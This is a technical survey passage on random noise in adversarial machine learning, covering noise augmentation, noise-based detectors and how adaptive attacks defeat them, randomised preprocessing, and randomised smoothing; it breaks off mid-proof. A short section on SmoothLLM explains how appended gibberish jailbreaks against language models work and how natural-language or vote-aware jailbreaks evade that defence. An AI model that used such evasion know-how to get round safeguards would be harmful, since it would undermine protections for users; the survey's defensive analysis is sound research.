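Some defences defeat gradient-based attacks without removing any adversarial examples. For example, a defence that rounds pixel values to a few levels makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to find errors. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that several published defences had this flaw.

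Random noise does not use gradients, so hiding them has no effect on it. Ford and colleagues tested a group of these failed ImageNet defences, including rounding, JPEG compression, denoising, and random resizing and padding, on images with Gaussian noise. None improved accuracy, whereas training on noise did. If a defence moves a roughly flat boundary further away, errors in noise must become rarer, so the lack of any improvement should have made the original claims suspect. The test also takes little compute, since it only requires running the network on noisy images.

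However, a sound defence can fail this test. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, withstands small changes to every pixel better than an ordinary network does. Yet in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to thresholding of pixel values, which the network seems to have learned. Thresholding erases small changes, but larger noise can push a pixel across the threshold, and the resulting decision boundary is far from flat.

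Passing the test proves even less. The noise-trained network in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues classified noisy images almost perfectly but misclassified nearly every attacked image. The test can therefore raise doubts about a defence, but it is no substitute for attacking it.

### When no errors appear

Suppose a tester draws 2,000 noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1 and finds 20 errors. The error rate is then between 0.6% and 1.5% with 95% confidence, so a flat boundary would be between 0.22 and 0.25 away. Even if the boundary isn't flat, the nearest error is no farther away than the length of the shortest noise vector that caused one of the 20 errors.

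Now suppose that none of the 2,000 copies is an error. If the true error rate is μ, the chance of seeing no errors in N draws is (1 − μ)^N. This falls to 5% when μ is about 3/N, so the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.15%. This bound holds for any boundary, but it sets no lower limit on the distance.

For example, there could be a ball of errors with radius 0.05 whose edge is 0.05 from a clean CIFAR-10 image. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 would land in this ball with probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, so no feasible number of draws would find it. Yet an attack of length just over 0.05 would succeed. The isoperimetric inequality does not help here, because it gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, and that limit grows without bound as the error rate approaches zero.

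If the boundary is flat, a run of draws without errors gives a minimum distance to it, but that minimum grows slowly with more draws. After 2,000 error-free draws, the error rate can be put below 0.15%, which places the boundary at least 0.30 away. A million error-free draws, 500 times as many, raise the minimum only to 0.45.

The tester could instead increase σ until errors appear, as Ford and colleagues did. This difference in noise strength explains much of the apparent conflict with Sutton and colleagues, who used noise at most ten times as long as the attack. On CIFAR-10, a flat boundary produces a 1% error rate only when the noise is about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary. But stronger noise samples the boundary further from the image, so the distance estimate depends on the boundary staying flat that far out.

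In high dimensions, good performance under random noise is also weak evidence of robustness to adversarial examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows that in linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the gap between ordinary performance and performance under most random perturbations shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, but the gap between ordinary and worst-case performance does not.

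## Does training on noisy inputs make a network harder to attack?

Noise augmentation moves the decision boundary, so it could help against attacks even though noise is a poor way to search for them. Ford and colleagues found that noise-trained networks still make errors in noise around most test images, but even a partial improvement would be worthwhile because adding noise takes so little compute. The improvement depends on the strength of the noise. When the noise is weak enough to leave the picture intact, a boundary that an attacker can easily reach barely affects the training loss, and noise strong enough to make the loss respond tends to reduce accuracy on clean images.

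### What noise and attacks add to the loss

Let L(x) be the network's loss at an image x, with the label and the network's weights held fixed. Write g for its gradient with respect to the image and H for its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Now let δ be random noise whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average g·δ is zero, because for every draw that goes uphill another goes equally far downhill. In the last term the products of different coordinates also average to zero, and only the squares remain. The average loss under noise is therefore about

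L(x) + (σ²/2) tr(H),

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the second derivatives along each coordinate. An attacker with a budget of Euclidean length ε simply goes uphill along g, which gives about

L(x) + ε‖g‖.

Adversarial training penalises the slope of the loss, while noise augmentation penalises only its curvature. Where the curvature is negative, noise lowers the loss.

Noise can still help, because curvature in the loss can come from slope in the network's output. Take the squared error (f(x) − y)², where f is the output and y the target. Half of σ² times the trace of the loss's Hessian is then σ²‖∇f‖² plus a term proportional to the error f(x) − y, which averages out if the outputs are right on average. The remaining term penalises how steeply the output responds to the input. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against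 Common Corruptions*, attribute this link between noise and regularisation to Bishop (1995). It holds only for small noise. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks with a gradient penalty directly, it helped little on corrupted images, so the link cannot explain the larger gains they got from noise at its usual strength.

### A linear classifier, worked through

For a linear classifier with labels y = ±1, let m = y(w·x + b) be the score in favour of the right label. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label is p = 1/(1 + e^m). The gradient has length p‖w‖, and the trace of the Hessian is p(1 − p)‖w‖². To leading order,

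- noise adds (σ²/2) p(1 − p)‖w‖²;
- an attack of length ε adds ε p‖w‖.

The attack lowers m by exactly ε‖w‖. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show that if the attack can instead change each coordinate by up to ε, m falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Suppose that the input has the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, ‖w‖ is 4 and m is 3, which puts the boundary 0.75 away. The average losses are then:

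| Perturbation | Typical length | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.049 |
| Noise, σ = 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.049 |
| Noise, σ = 0.25 | 13.9 | 0.075 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0.313 |

Noise of the same length as the attack adds 0.00003 to the loss, which is too little to show in the table. Noise 28 times as long adds about a tenth as much as the attack.

### How strong the noise has to be

If a flat boundary is only one or two σ from the data, many noisy copies fall on the wrong side, whatever the number of dimensions, so moving the boundary away greatly reduces the training loss. Once it is several σ away, hardly any copies cross it, and moving it further barely reduces the loss.

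Attacks on CIFAR-10 are commonly limited to changing each colour value by 8/255, which allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. Noise drawn uniformly from the same range has a standard deviation of 0.018 per colour value, so it would cross a flat boundary at distance 0.1 from the image about once in 60 million draws. A network could therefore classify all its noisy training images correctly and still have a boundary 17 times closer to an image than the furthest point an attacker can reach.

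A boundary at distance 1 would affect training only if σ were roughly a third of the full brightness range or more, and noise that strong obscures much of the picture. This may be less of a problem on larger images, where the same σ hides less of what a viewer can recognise.

### The control experiment of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered by that much because the originals are almost purely black and white.

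Adversarial training gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on FGSM examples. Control networks trained instead on digits with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel. One kind of noise randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel, and the other drew each pixel's change uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25.

| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
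|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Noise of ±0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the failure by noting that zero-mean noise has an expected product of zero with any fixed direction, so its first-order effect cancels on average. In a linear model with 784 equally weighted pixels, for example, FGSM shifts the score 28 times as far as the ±0.25 noise typically does, so training on the noise prepares the network for a much smaller disturbance. They describe adversarial training as a search among the noisy inputs for the few that are hard.

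FGSM is a weak attack by later standards. Noise-trained networks that fail against it will also fail against a strong attack, but the 17.9% figure is less reliable, because a network can learn to resist single-step attacks and still fail against the many steps of PGD. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, call this catastrophic overfitting and suggest that it spoiled earlier attempts at training with FGSM. Their version starts each FGSM step from a random point within the allowed range. With it, they trained a CIFAR-10 network in six minutes that kept 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Noise helps here by providing the starting point of a search for harmful perturbations.

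The 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with the control. Only the adversarially trained network kept any useful accuracy under their stronger, 20-step attack.

### Stronger noise on CIFAR-10

All of these comparisons used noise of the same size as the attack, which, given the arithmetic above, almost guarantees that noise will do worse. Sutton and colleagues used much more noise when they retrained their two-class CIFAR-10 networks. They added a layer that applied fresh noise to every training image and was switched off after training. The noise came either from a cube, with each colour value changing by at most a, or from a ball of radius b. They paired the values of a and b so that both kinds of noise had about the same Euclidean length and any difference in results would be due to shape.

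The figures below are averages on test images over the nine reported pairs of classes. The top row shows the ordinary networks for the same pairs.

| Training noise | Typical length | Accuracy | Attackable | Mean attack length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Cube, a = 0.1 | 3.2 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| Ball, b = 3.2 | 3.2 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| Cube, a = 0.5 | 16 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
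| Ball, b = 16 | 16 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| Cube, a = 1 | 32 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |
| Ball, b = 32 | 32 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

The shape of the noise made little difference. The strongest noise lowered accuracy by about nine points and did not change the share of attackable images. Sutton and colleagues conclude that training with noise has little effect on vulnerability and considerably reduces accuracy. They also note that successful attacks got longer as the training noise got stronger. That is true among the noise-trained networks, but their average length was 0.91 without noise and 0.51 with the weakest noise, and only the strongest noise raised it above 0.91.

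The averages hide large differences between pairs. With the strongest cube noise, the mean attack length for birds against cats rose from 0.37 to 1.05, while for cars against birds it fell from 1.35 to 0.64. For ships against trucks, accuracy dropped from 95.8% to 74.6%.

### What this experiment could detect

The share of attackable images is a poor measure of the benefit of training on noisy inputs, because an image counts as attackable if the search finds any successful attack up to a length of 5. That limit is more than five times the average length of a successful attack on the ordinary networks, so most images would still count as attackable even if training doubled every margin. In the birds-versus-cats task, the attack length nearly tripled, but the attackable share rose from 90.0% to 92.4%.

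The share of attackable images may also change for reasons unrelated to the boundary. These networks end in a sigmoid, which keeps the output between 0 and 1, and their loss is the squared error. When the output is extremely close to the right label, the gradient can round to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. If noise makes the outputs less extreme, this method can attack more images even if no boundary has moved, which might explain why the share rose with the weakest noise. More accurate gradients would also shorten the recorded attacks, so the fall to 0.51 doesn't prove that the boundary came closer.

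Mean attack length is the more informative column, but it covers only images that the network classifies correctly and that the attack then defeats. This is a problem because, as Sutton and colleagues point out, images near the boundary are the easiest to attack and also the most likely to be misclassified by a less accurate network, in which case they drop out of the average.

A rough calculation shows that the images that dropped out of the pool could account for the whole overall gain. About 84% of test images were in the pool without noise, and about 76% with the strongest cube noise. If the missing tenth of the pool had attack lengths near zero, removing them would raise the average from 0.91 to 1.01, which matches the table. The missing images cannot account for the gain on birds against cats, where the same calculation gives a rise from 0.37 to only 0.40. So strong noise probably did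 move the boundary for some pairs, but it also lowered accuracy on birds against cats from 85.2% to 76.4%.

Training on noisy images may reduce accuracy on clean ones more than it has to. Kireev and colleagues found that a network can overfit to the strength of its training noise. They trained a CIFAR-10 network entirely on images with noise of σ = 0.05, then measured its average loss on 1,000 test images at many noise levels. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose with weaker or stronger noise, so the network did worse on clean images than on images with noise like that in its training set. Adding noise to only half of each training batch reduced the problem and raised clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. Sutton and colleagues added far stronger noise to every training image and tested on clean ones, so their results may reflect the same problem.

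A fairer test would plot the share of all test images that the network still gets right at each attack length. It would also include an adversarially trained network. Because this experiment lacks one, Sutton and colleagues must rely on other people's comparisons for their statement that adversarial training is needed instead.

### The case for Gaussian augmentation

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) reach the opposite conclusion in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*. They argue that adversarial training usually strengthens the network in only one direction per image, whereas noise covers many. Gaussian noise in particular should teach the network to lose confidence gradually as inputs get further from a training image. Their method trains on ten noisy copies of each image, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10, and optionally caps the network's activations.

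The problem with the argument about directions is that there are so many of them. Ten random directions in 3,072 dimensions are all nearly perpendicular to the one an attacker would choose.

Their results are better than that objection suggests. They raised the FGSM perturbation in small increments until the network's answer changed, then divided the perturbation's size by the length of the image vector. This ratio averaged 0.44 for the noise-trained network, 0.20 for an undefended one and 0.23 for one trained on FGSM examples.

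The weight this evidence deserves depends on the attacks. Since the noise is gone once training ends, the attacker faces an ordinary network with ordinary gradients, and well-tuned PGD on the defended network is enough for an adaptive attack. Zantedeschi and colleagues attacked the defended network directly only with variants of FGSM. They ran stronger attacks, including DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which both search over many steps for a very small perturbation, on a different, undefended network and then showed the resulting images to the defended one.

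Such transferred images are a lenient test, because a perturbation that only just fools one network often fails on another. The undefended CIFAR-10 network still classified 77.8% of the transferred Carlini–Wagner images correctly. The noise-trained network did slightly worse, at 76.6%, and was also slightly worse on DeepFool. Its clear gains on CIFAR-10 were against transferred FGSM images, where accuracy rose from 51.6% to 60.0%, and FGSM with a random first step, where it rose from 57.2% to 71.9%. On MNIST, it did better than the undefended network against every transferred attack.

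The results differ between the datasets as one would expect if σ has to be comparable to the distance to the decision boundary. Noise of 0.3 is tolerable on black-and-white digits, and it reaches much further than the 0.05 used on photographs. The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing, because Zantedeschi and colleagues used a version that trained on single-step FGSM examples and barely improved on the undefended network. Catastrophic overfitting may partly explain the small improvement.

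### Noise carried through the layers

Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023) make a bolder claim in *May the Noise be with you*, reporting "empirically similar robustness to adversarial training" without any adversarial examples. They add Gaussian noise to the output of the network's first layer. Instead of sampling the noise, they calculate how it spreads through the rest of the network, treating each later value as a Gaussian with a mean and a variance. The training loss is the squared error of the mean outputs, minus the average probability that the right class's output exceeds each of the others. They remove the noise after training.

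Arous and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with PGD and FGSM, and robustness rose with σ. PGD on the final, noise-free network is the right kind of attack, but the robustness curves compare the method only with an undefended network. Adversarial training appears only in a pair of plots of clean accuracy, which falls as σ grows in one and as the attack budget grows in the other. Arous and colleagues say they did not intend a quantitative comparison. Their paper also includes an adaptive attack, but only against defences that add noise at test time.

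It is also unclear why the method should work. In a real network, large weights amplify noise, so training with noise penalises outputs that change steeply with the input. Arous and colleagues simplify the calculation so that the variances depend on σ but not on the weights. The probability term then rewards wide gaps between the class outputs rather than a flat response to the input. The robustness they measured may be real, but the gradient penalty in the loss expansion doesn't explain it. The claim that the method matches adversarial training needs a test of both kinds of network under the same strong attack.

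### Where averaging is the right goal

Kireev and colleagues compare noise augmentation with adversarial training on ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and sensor noise, rather than adversarial attacks. They point out that noise augmentation in effect minimises the average loss over a sphere whose radius is the typical length of the noise, and doesn't guarantee low loss inside the sphere, where an attacker looks. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss in a ball.

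Optimizing for the average case still works well on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network was 74.6% accurate, one trained entirely on noisy images 80.5%, and one trained adversarially with a small Euclidean budget 83.4%. A network trained with noise on half its images did best, at 85.0%. Some of that lead comes from the test, which includes Gaussian noise among its 15 corruptions, and noise augmentation lowered accuracy on weather and digital corruptions.

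These tests did not include an attacker, so the results should not be taken as evidence of robustness to attack. Among adversarially trained networks, those trained against weaker attacks did better on corrupted images. Training against changes of up to 1/255 per colour value gave 82.7% accuracy on these images, while the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training.

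## Can noise at test time expose or neutralise an attacked input?

At test time the network is fixed, and the operator adds noise to each incoming image. An attacked image is already on the wrong side of the decision boundary, often only just, so a little noise may be enough to move it back. Noise is a poor probe because it rarely changes the network's answer for a clean image, but that stability could help here. If noise often changes the answer for an attacked image, the operator can use it to tell attacked images from clean ones.

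### How far past the boundary the attack goes

If the boundary is flat and the attacked image lies a distance m beyond it, Gaussian noise restores the original answer with probability Φ(−m/σ), which is the earlier flat-boundary formula with m in place of ε.

If σ = 0.1 and a clean image is 0.5 from the boundary, noise changes the classifier's answer about once in 3.5 million draws. An attack that barely crosses the boundary, with a length of 0.52 for example, leaves the image 0.02 past it. Noise then restores the original answer in 42% of draws, so a handful of noisy copies would reveal the attack. If the attacker continues to a length of 0.8, the image is 0.3 past the boundary and noise restores the answer in only 0.13% of draws. At a length of 1.0, the attacked image is as far from the boundary as the clean one was, so noise cannot be used to tell them apart. That length is well within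 the usual limit on CIFAR-10 attacks, which allows up to 1.74.

Φ(−m/σ) is also below one half for every positive m, so most noisy copies still get the wrong answer and a majority vote would return it. With a flat boundary, noise can therefore expose a careless attack but not neutralise it.

### Detectors that measure the response to noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, look at the network's scores instead of waiting for its answer to change. Suppose the network labels an image x as class y. For every other class z, they add noise η many times and compute the average change in the log-odds, which is the score of z minus the score of y:

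average of [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)].

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so they standardise each average using the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity on training images. They flag the image if the result for any z exceeds the threshold for that pair of classes. They set these thresholds to keep false alarms at about 1%.

If the log-odds were a linear function of the image, noise would raise and lower them equally, so the average change would be zero. The detector must therefore be detecting curvature. Measurements by Roth and colleagues support this. Their attacked images were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary, compared with 0.27 for clean images, so the detector did not depend on attacks that barely crossed the boundary. They suggest that an attacked image sits in a narrow cone surrounded by the true class, so a step in almost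 any sideways direction raises the true class's score.

The true class's score usually did not rise enough for that class to win, so adding noise alone did not generally restore the right answer. Roth and colleagues trained a second classifier to infer the true class from the pattern of score changes. This correction raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem that an attacker can pass a noise test by pushing an image further past the decision boundary. Its detector uses two tests and rejects an image that fails either. The first adds Gaussian noise and checks whether the network's output probabilities change too much. The second runs an attack on the incoming image and counts the gradient steps needed to change its label. Clean images usually need few steps because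 they are close to some boundary. An image pushed deep into the wrong class to pass the noise test should need suspiciously many.

### What happens when the attacker knows about the detector

Both groups reported high detection rates against attackers who did not know about the detector. Roth and colleagues detected 99.1% of attacks on their best CIFAR-10 network and 99.6% to 99.9% on five ImageNet networks, with false alarm rates between 0.2% and 1.9%. Yu and colleagues detected at least 97.6% of attacks on ImageNet, with a 5% false alarm rate, when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.03.

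Both groups also tried their own adaptive attacks. The table gives the share of attacks detected, with the false-alarm rate in brackets. For Yu and colleagues, it gives the worst result across the attacks they tried. Those attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.1, a larger limit that often allows visible distortion.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
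| Roth and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 99.1% (0.2%) | 71.4% (4.5%) |
| Yu and colleagues, ImageNet, combined tests | 67.8% (10%) | 26.4% (10%) |
| Yu and colleagues, ImageNet, noise test alone | not reported | 1.3% (10%) |

The noise test alone caught 1.3% of attacks, while flagging one image in ten at random would catch 10%. The attacked images therefore scored as more normal than clean images did. The flat-boundary formula predicts this when m is larger than the clean image's distance from the boundary.

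Most of the remaining protection came from the gradient test. Allowing the detector to reject 20% of legitimate images raised the worst result for the combined tests to 49%, compared with 6.6% for noise alone. The combined detector took about five seconds to clear a clean image, mostly because of the gradient steps.

These figures are still too favourable, because a detection rate measured against one attack is only an upper limit on the rate against the best attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, including both of these detectors, and circumvented all of them. The designers of nearly all thirteen had already run their own adaptive evaluations. A comparison in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists a 100% success rate for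 the adaptive attack on the detector of Roth and colleagues. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports the criticism that this detector relies on the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

### Weak and strong noise in vision-language models

More recent work on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to written class names, shows how much the strength of the noise matters. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured drift, the distance that noise moves CLIP's internal representation of an image. Under weak noise, attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones. An earlier defence had treated this false stability as a sign of attack, but it also flagged more than a quarter of clean images. Under stronger noise, attacked images drifted much further than clean ones. Malik and colleagues found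 the same reversal with both uniform and Gaussian noise, and on ImageNet.

Strong noise also neutralised many attacks. Averaged over eight image collections, CLIP correctly classified 76.1% of clean images and 0.01% of images attacked with changes of up to 4/255 per colour value. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every image raised accuracy on attacked images to 60.5%.

A flat boundary cannot explain a recovery that large, because noise would then restore fewer than half of the correct answers. Noise also rarely undoes much of the attack by pushing the image straight back. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise of this strength has a total length of about 42 but moves the image only about 0.11 along any one direction fixed in advance, while the attack can be up to 6.1 long. The wrong answer must instead depend on a delicate pattern that large sideways movements destroy. This agrees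 with the cone that Roth and colleagues described, although noise did not usually restore the correct answer in their experiments.

Strong noise lowers accuracy on clean images. Malik and colleagues therefore add it once, measure the drift, and apply a defence only if the drift exceeds a threshold. About 90% of clean images did not trigger the defence. When this check replaced the weak-noise trigger in the earlier defence, accuracy on clean images rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on attacked images stayed at about 70%.

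None of these experiments tested adaptive attacks. Malik and colleagues made the adversarial examples on the undefended model, assuming that attackers use the public version of CLIP and don't know about the defence. They argue that this is realistic, and it may be for some deployments. But earlier detectors also did well under that assumption, and an attacker who knew about the gate could look for perturbations that keep drift low under strong noise. The separation between clean and attacked images also largely disappeared in two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, so the gate is of little use on networks that are already more robust.

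### Why a reliable detector would be surprising

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detection is closer in difficulty to classification than it seems, even though a detector may reject a suspicious image without working out what it shows. A detector is robust at distance ε for an image if it accepts and correctly labels the clean image, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an image.

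Given an image that may carry an attack of length up to ε/2, the classifier runs the detector and uses its label if the detector accepts the image. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of that image for one that the detector accepts, and uses that point's label. The search must succeed, because the original clean image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted point is at most ε/2 from the attacked image, which is at most ε/2 from the clean one, so the point is within ε of the clean image, where the detector gives no wrong labels.

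Conversely, a similar argument shows that a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified point within ε/2, though its accuracy on clean images may fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

The search is far too slow to run on a real network, so the proof doesn't yield a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, then a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must exist. The best result at 4/255 at the time, without extra data, was about 79%. He argues that being slow doesn't make such a classifier more believable, because nobody knows how to use extra computation to gain this kind of robustness. The evidence points to a shortage of data, and the construction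 needs no more training data than the detector.

The claims made for 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined implied classifiers far more robust than any known. For example, the best CIFAR-10 network from Roth and colleagues had 96.2% clean accuracy, with 0.2% false alarms and 0.9% missed attacks at 8/255. If those rates held against every attack, they would imply a classifier with about 95% robust accuracy at 4/255.

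The theorem implies that a claim that a detector withstands all attackers needs as much scrutiny as a claimed breakthrough in robust classification. It does not rule out robust detectors, and it does not apply to filters meant only for attackers who don't know about them. Tramèr notes that the result extends easily to randomised detectors, so adding noise does not avoid it.

### Randomised preprocessing

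An operator can also apply a random transformation to every image and use the network's answer, without trying to detect attacks. Guo, Rana and colleagues tested several transformations on ImageNet in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), including image quilting, which reassembles an image from small patches. They reported that their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks when the attacker knew the network but not the defence, and 90% when the attacker had no access to the network. They credited this partly to randomness, which makes it hard for an attacker to predict the network's input.

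In their comparison, Gao and colleagues list a 100% success rate against this defence for an adaptive attack that averaged over the randomness at every step. When they removed the averaging, the attack still succeeded 99.0% of the time. An attack that takes many small steps averages over the randomness anyway, because it meets a different random transformation at each step. Gao and colleagues conclude that most such defences are not random enough to disturb even a standard attack.

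A strong random transformation reduces accuracy unless the network learns to tolerate it. But if the network tolerates it perfectly, the transformation has no effect on the network's answer, so it cannot protect against an attack.

Gao and colleagues work this out for inputs that are single numbers. The two classes are normally distributed around −1 and +1 with standard deviation 1, and the undefended classifier checks whether the input is positive. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, representing a transformation that shifts inputs as well as randomising them. For σ = 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give:

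| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, original classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many noisy copies | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. By this measure, noise helps a little at first, but the benefit shrinks as the classifier adapts to the noise and disappears when the classifier takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. They prove that the trade-off between adapting to the noise and robustness is strict in their setting. They also found that image networks became less robust after fine-tuning on transformed images.

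Noise looks even worse in the last column, which counts all inputs. It never raises the share that the classifier gets right under attack. Without the vote, it lowers that share, because the ordinary errors it causes outnumber the adversarial errors it prevents.

This example has a single fixed threshold, so a vote over noisy copies reproduces the original classifier. Such a vote can move a curved boundary, and randomised smoothing derives its certificates from it.

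Noise can also give a guarantee without a vote. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) prove that if a classifier adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each input and answers once, an attack of Euclidean length α can raise its average error rate by at most 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1. For α = 0.5, this bound is 68 percentage points at σ = 0.25 and 38 at σ = 0.5. The guarantee is useful only if the classifier remains accurate under the noise, so the operator still has to trade accuracy for protection.

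### Voting over altered prompts

SmoothLLM, a defence that Alexander Robey and others proposed in 2023, applies a similar vote to language models. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse or comply. It mainly targets jailbreaks that add a string of apparent gibberish, found by automated search, to a harmful request. Such strings often stop working when a few characters change, and the method's formal guarantee assumes that they do, much as one might assume that an attacked image is barely past the boundary. A jailbreak written in ordinary language can still work after a few typos, and an attacker who knows about the vote can search for strings that do too. The method is therefore best regarded as a filter for brittle attacks, not a general safeguard. It also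 multiplies the computation needed for each reply by the number of copies.

### Attackers who can only send queries

Noise is more promising against an attacker who cannot see inside the network and must learn from its outputs. Such an attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting an image x and a slightly altered copy x + μu, where u is a random direction and μ sets the size of the change, and comparing the two scores. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise of size ν to every query. The difference between the scores then depends partly on this noise, which can hide the small effect that the attacker wants to measure.

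The effect depends on ν/μ, the ratio of the operator's noise to the attacker's. Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of queries an attack needs, and the bound is proportional to (ν/μ + 0.71)². It is almost six times higher when the two noise levels are equal than when the operator adds none. But a defender needs a lower bound, the fewest queries that could be enough. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, small noise did little to stop one standard attack, which almost never failed when both sides used noise of 0.01.

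An attacker can respond by making μ larger, but this gives a cruder estimate of the gradient. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to between 23% and 26%. The attacker can also repeat each query and average the replies, but halving the noise takes four times as many queries. Qin and colleagues therefore argue that averaging gives the attacker only limited help. The extra queries matter most when the operator limits or charges for them.

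The operator can't raise ν freely either, because doing so lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Fine-tuning the network on noisy images allows more noise for the same accuracy, and Qin and colleagues report that it improves the balance between accuracy and defence. They also found that adding noise to an adversarially trained network raised its accuracy under one strong query-based attack by up to 23.1%. They think taking a majority vote on each query would be counterproductive, because it would also give the attacker steadier replies.

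This protection covers only attacks that depend on the replies. An attacker can instead build the perturbation on a different network and send the finished image once, which leaves no feedback for the noise to corrupt.

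## How does randomised smoothing turn noise into a certificate?

Randomised smoothing certifies the network's majority vote over noisy copies of an image, not the network itself, which may still have adversarial examples close to every image. The guarantee holds because adding noise to an image and to a slightly altered version of it produces two distributions of pictures that largely overlap. The share of votes for each class therefore can't differ much between them, so a clear majority on one implies at least a narrow majority on the other.

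### The theorem

Let f be the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Suppose that, on noisy copies of an image x, f returns class A with probability at least pA and every other class with probability at most pB, where pA is the larger. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that g returns A for every perturbed image x + δ whose perturbation δ has a Euclidean length below

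R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If σ = 0.5 and f assigns 99% of the noisy copies to the top class, the radius is 1.16.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be a network of any size and design. This was a large practical advantage in 2019, when other certification methods could not handle networks big enough for ImageNet.

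Ford and colleagues used the same expression, σΦ⁻¹(pA), to estimate the distance to the boundary of f, assuming that boundary is flat. The expression is also a lower bound on the distance to the boundary of g, whatever the shape of f's boundary.

### The proof

Suppose there are two classes, "cat" and "not cat", and let K be the region of input space where f outputs "cat". The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud around x, and K contains a fraction pA of it. If an attacker shifts x by δ, the whole cloud shifts by δ. To prove that g still outputs "cat", we have to show that K contains more than half of the shifted cloud.

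We know only what share of the old cloud K contains, so the proof uses the worst case. Among all regions that contain a share pA of the old cloud, this is the one that contains the least of the new cloud.

At any point z, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old cloud is

exp[(δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²].

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and rises with that distance. The worst region should therefore be the points with the lowest ratio, which are all the points on the near side of some plane perpendicular to δ. We call this half-space H, place the plane so that H contains exactly pA of the old cloud, and call the ratio on the plane t.

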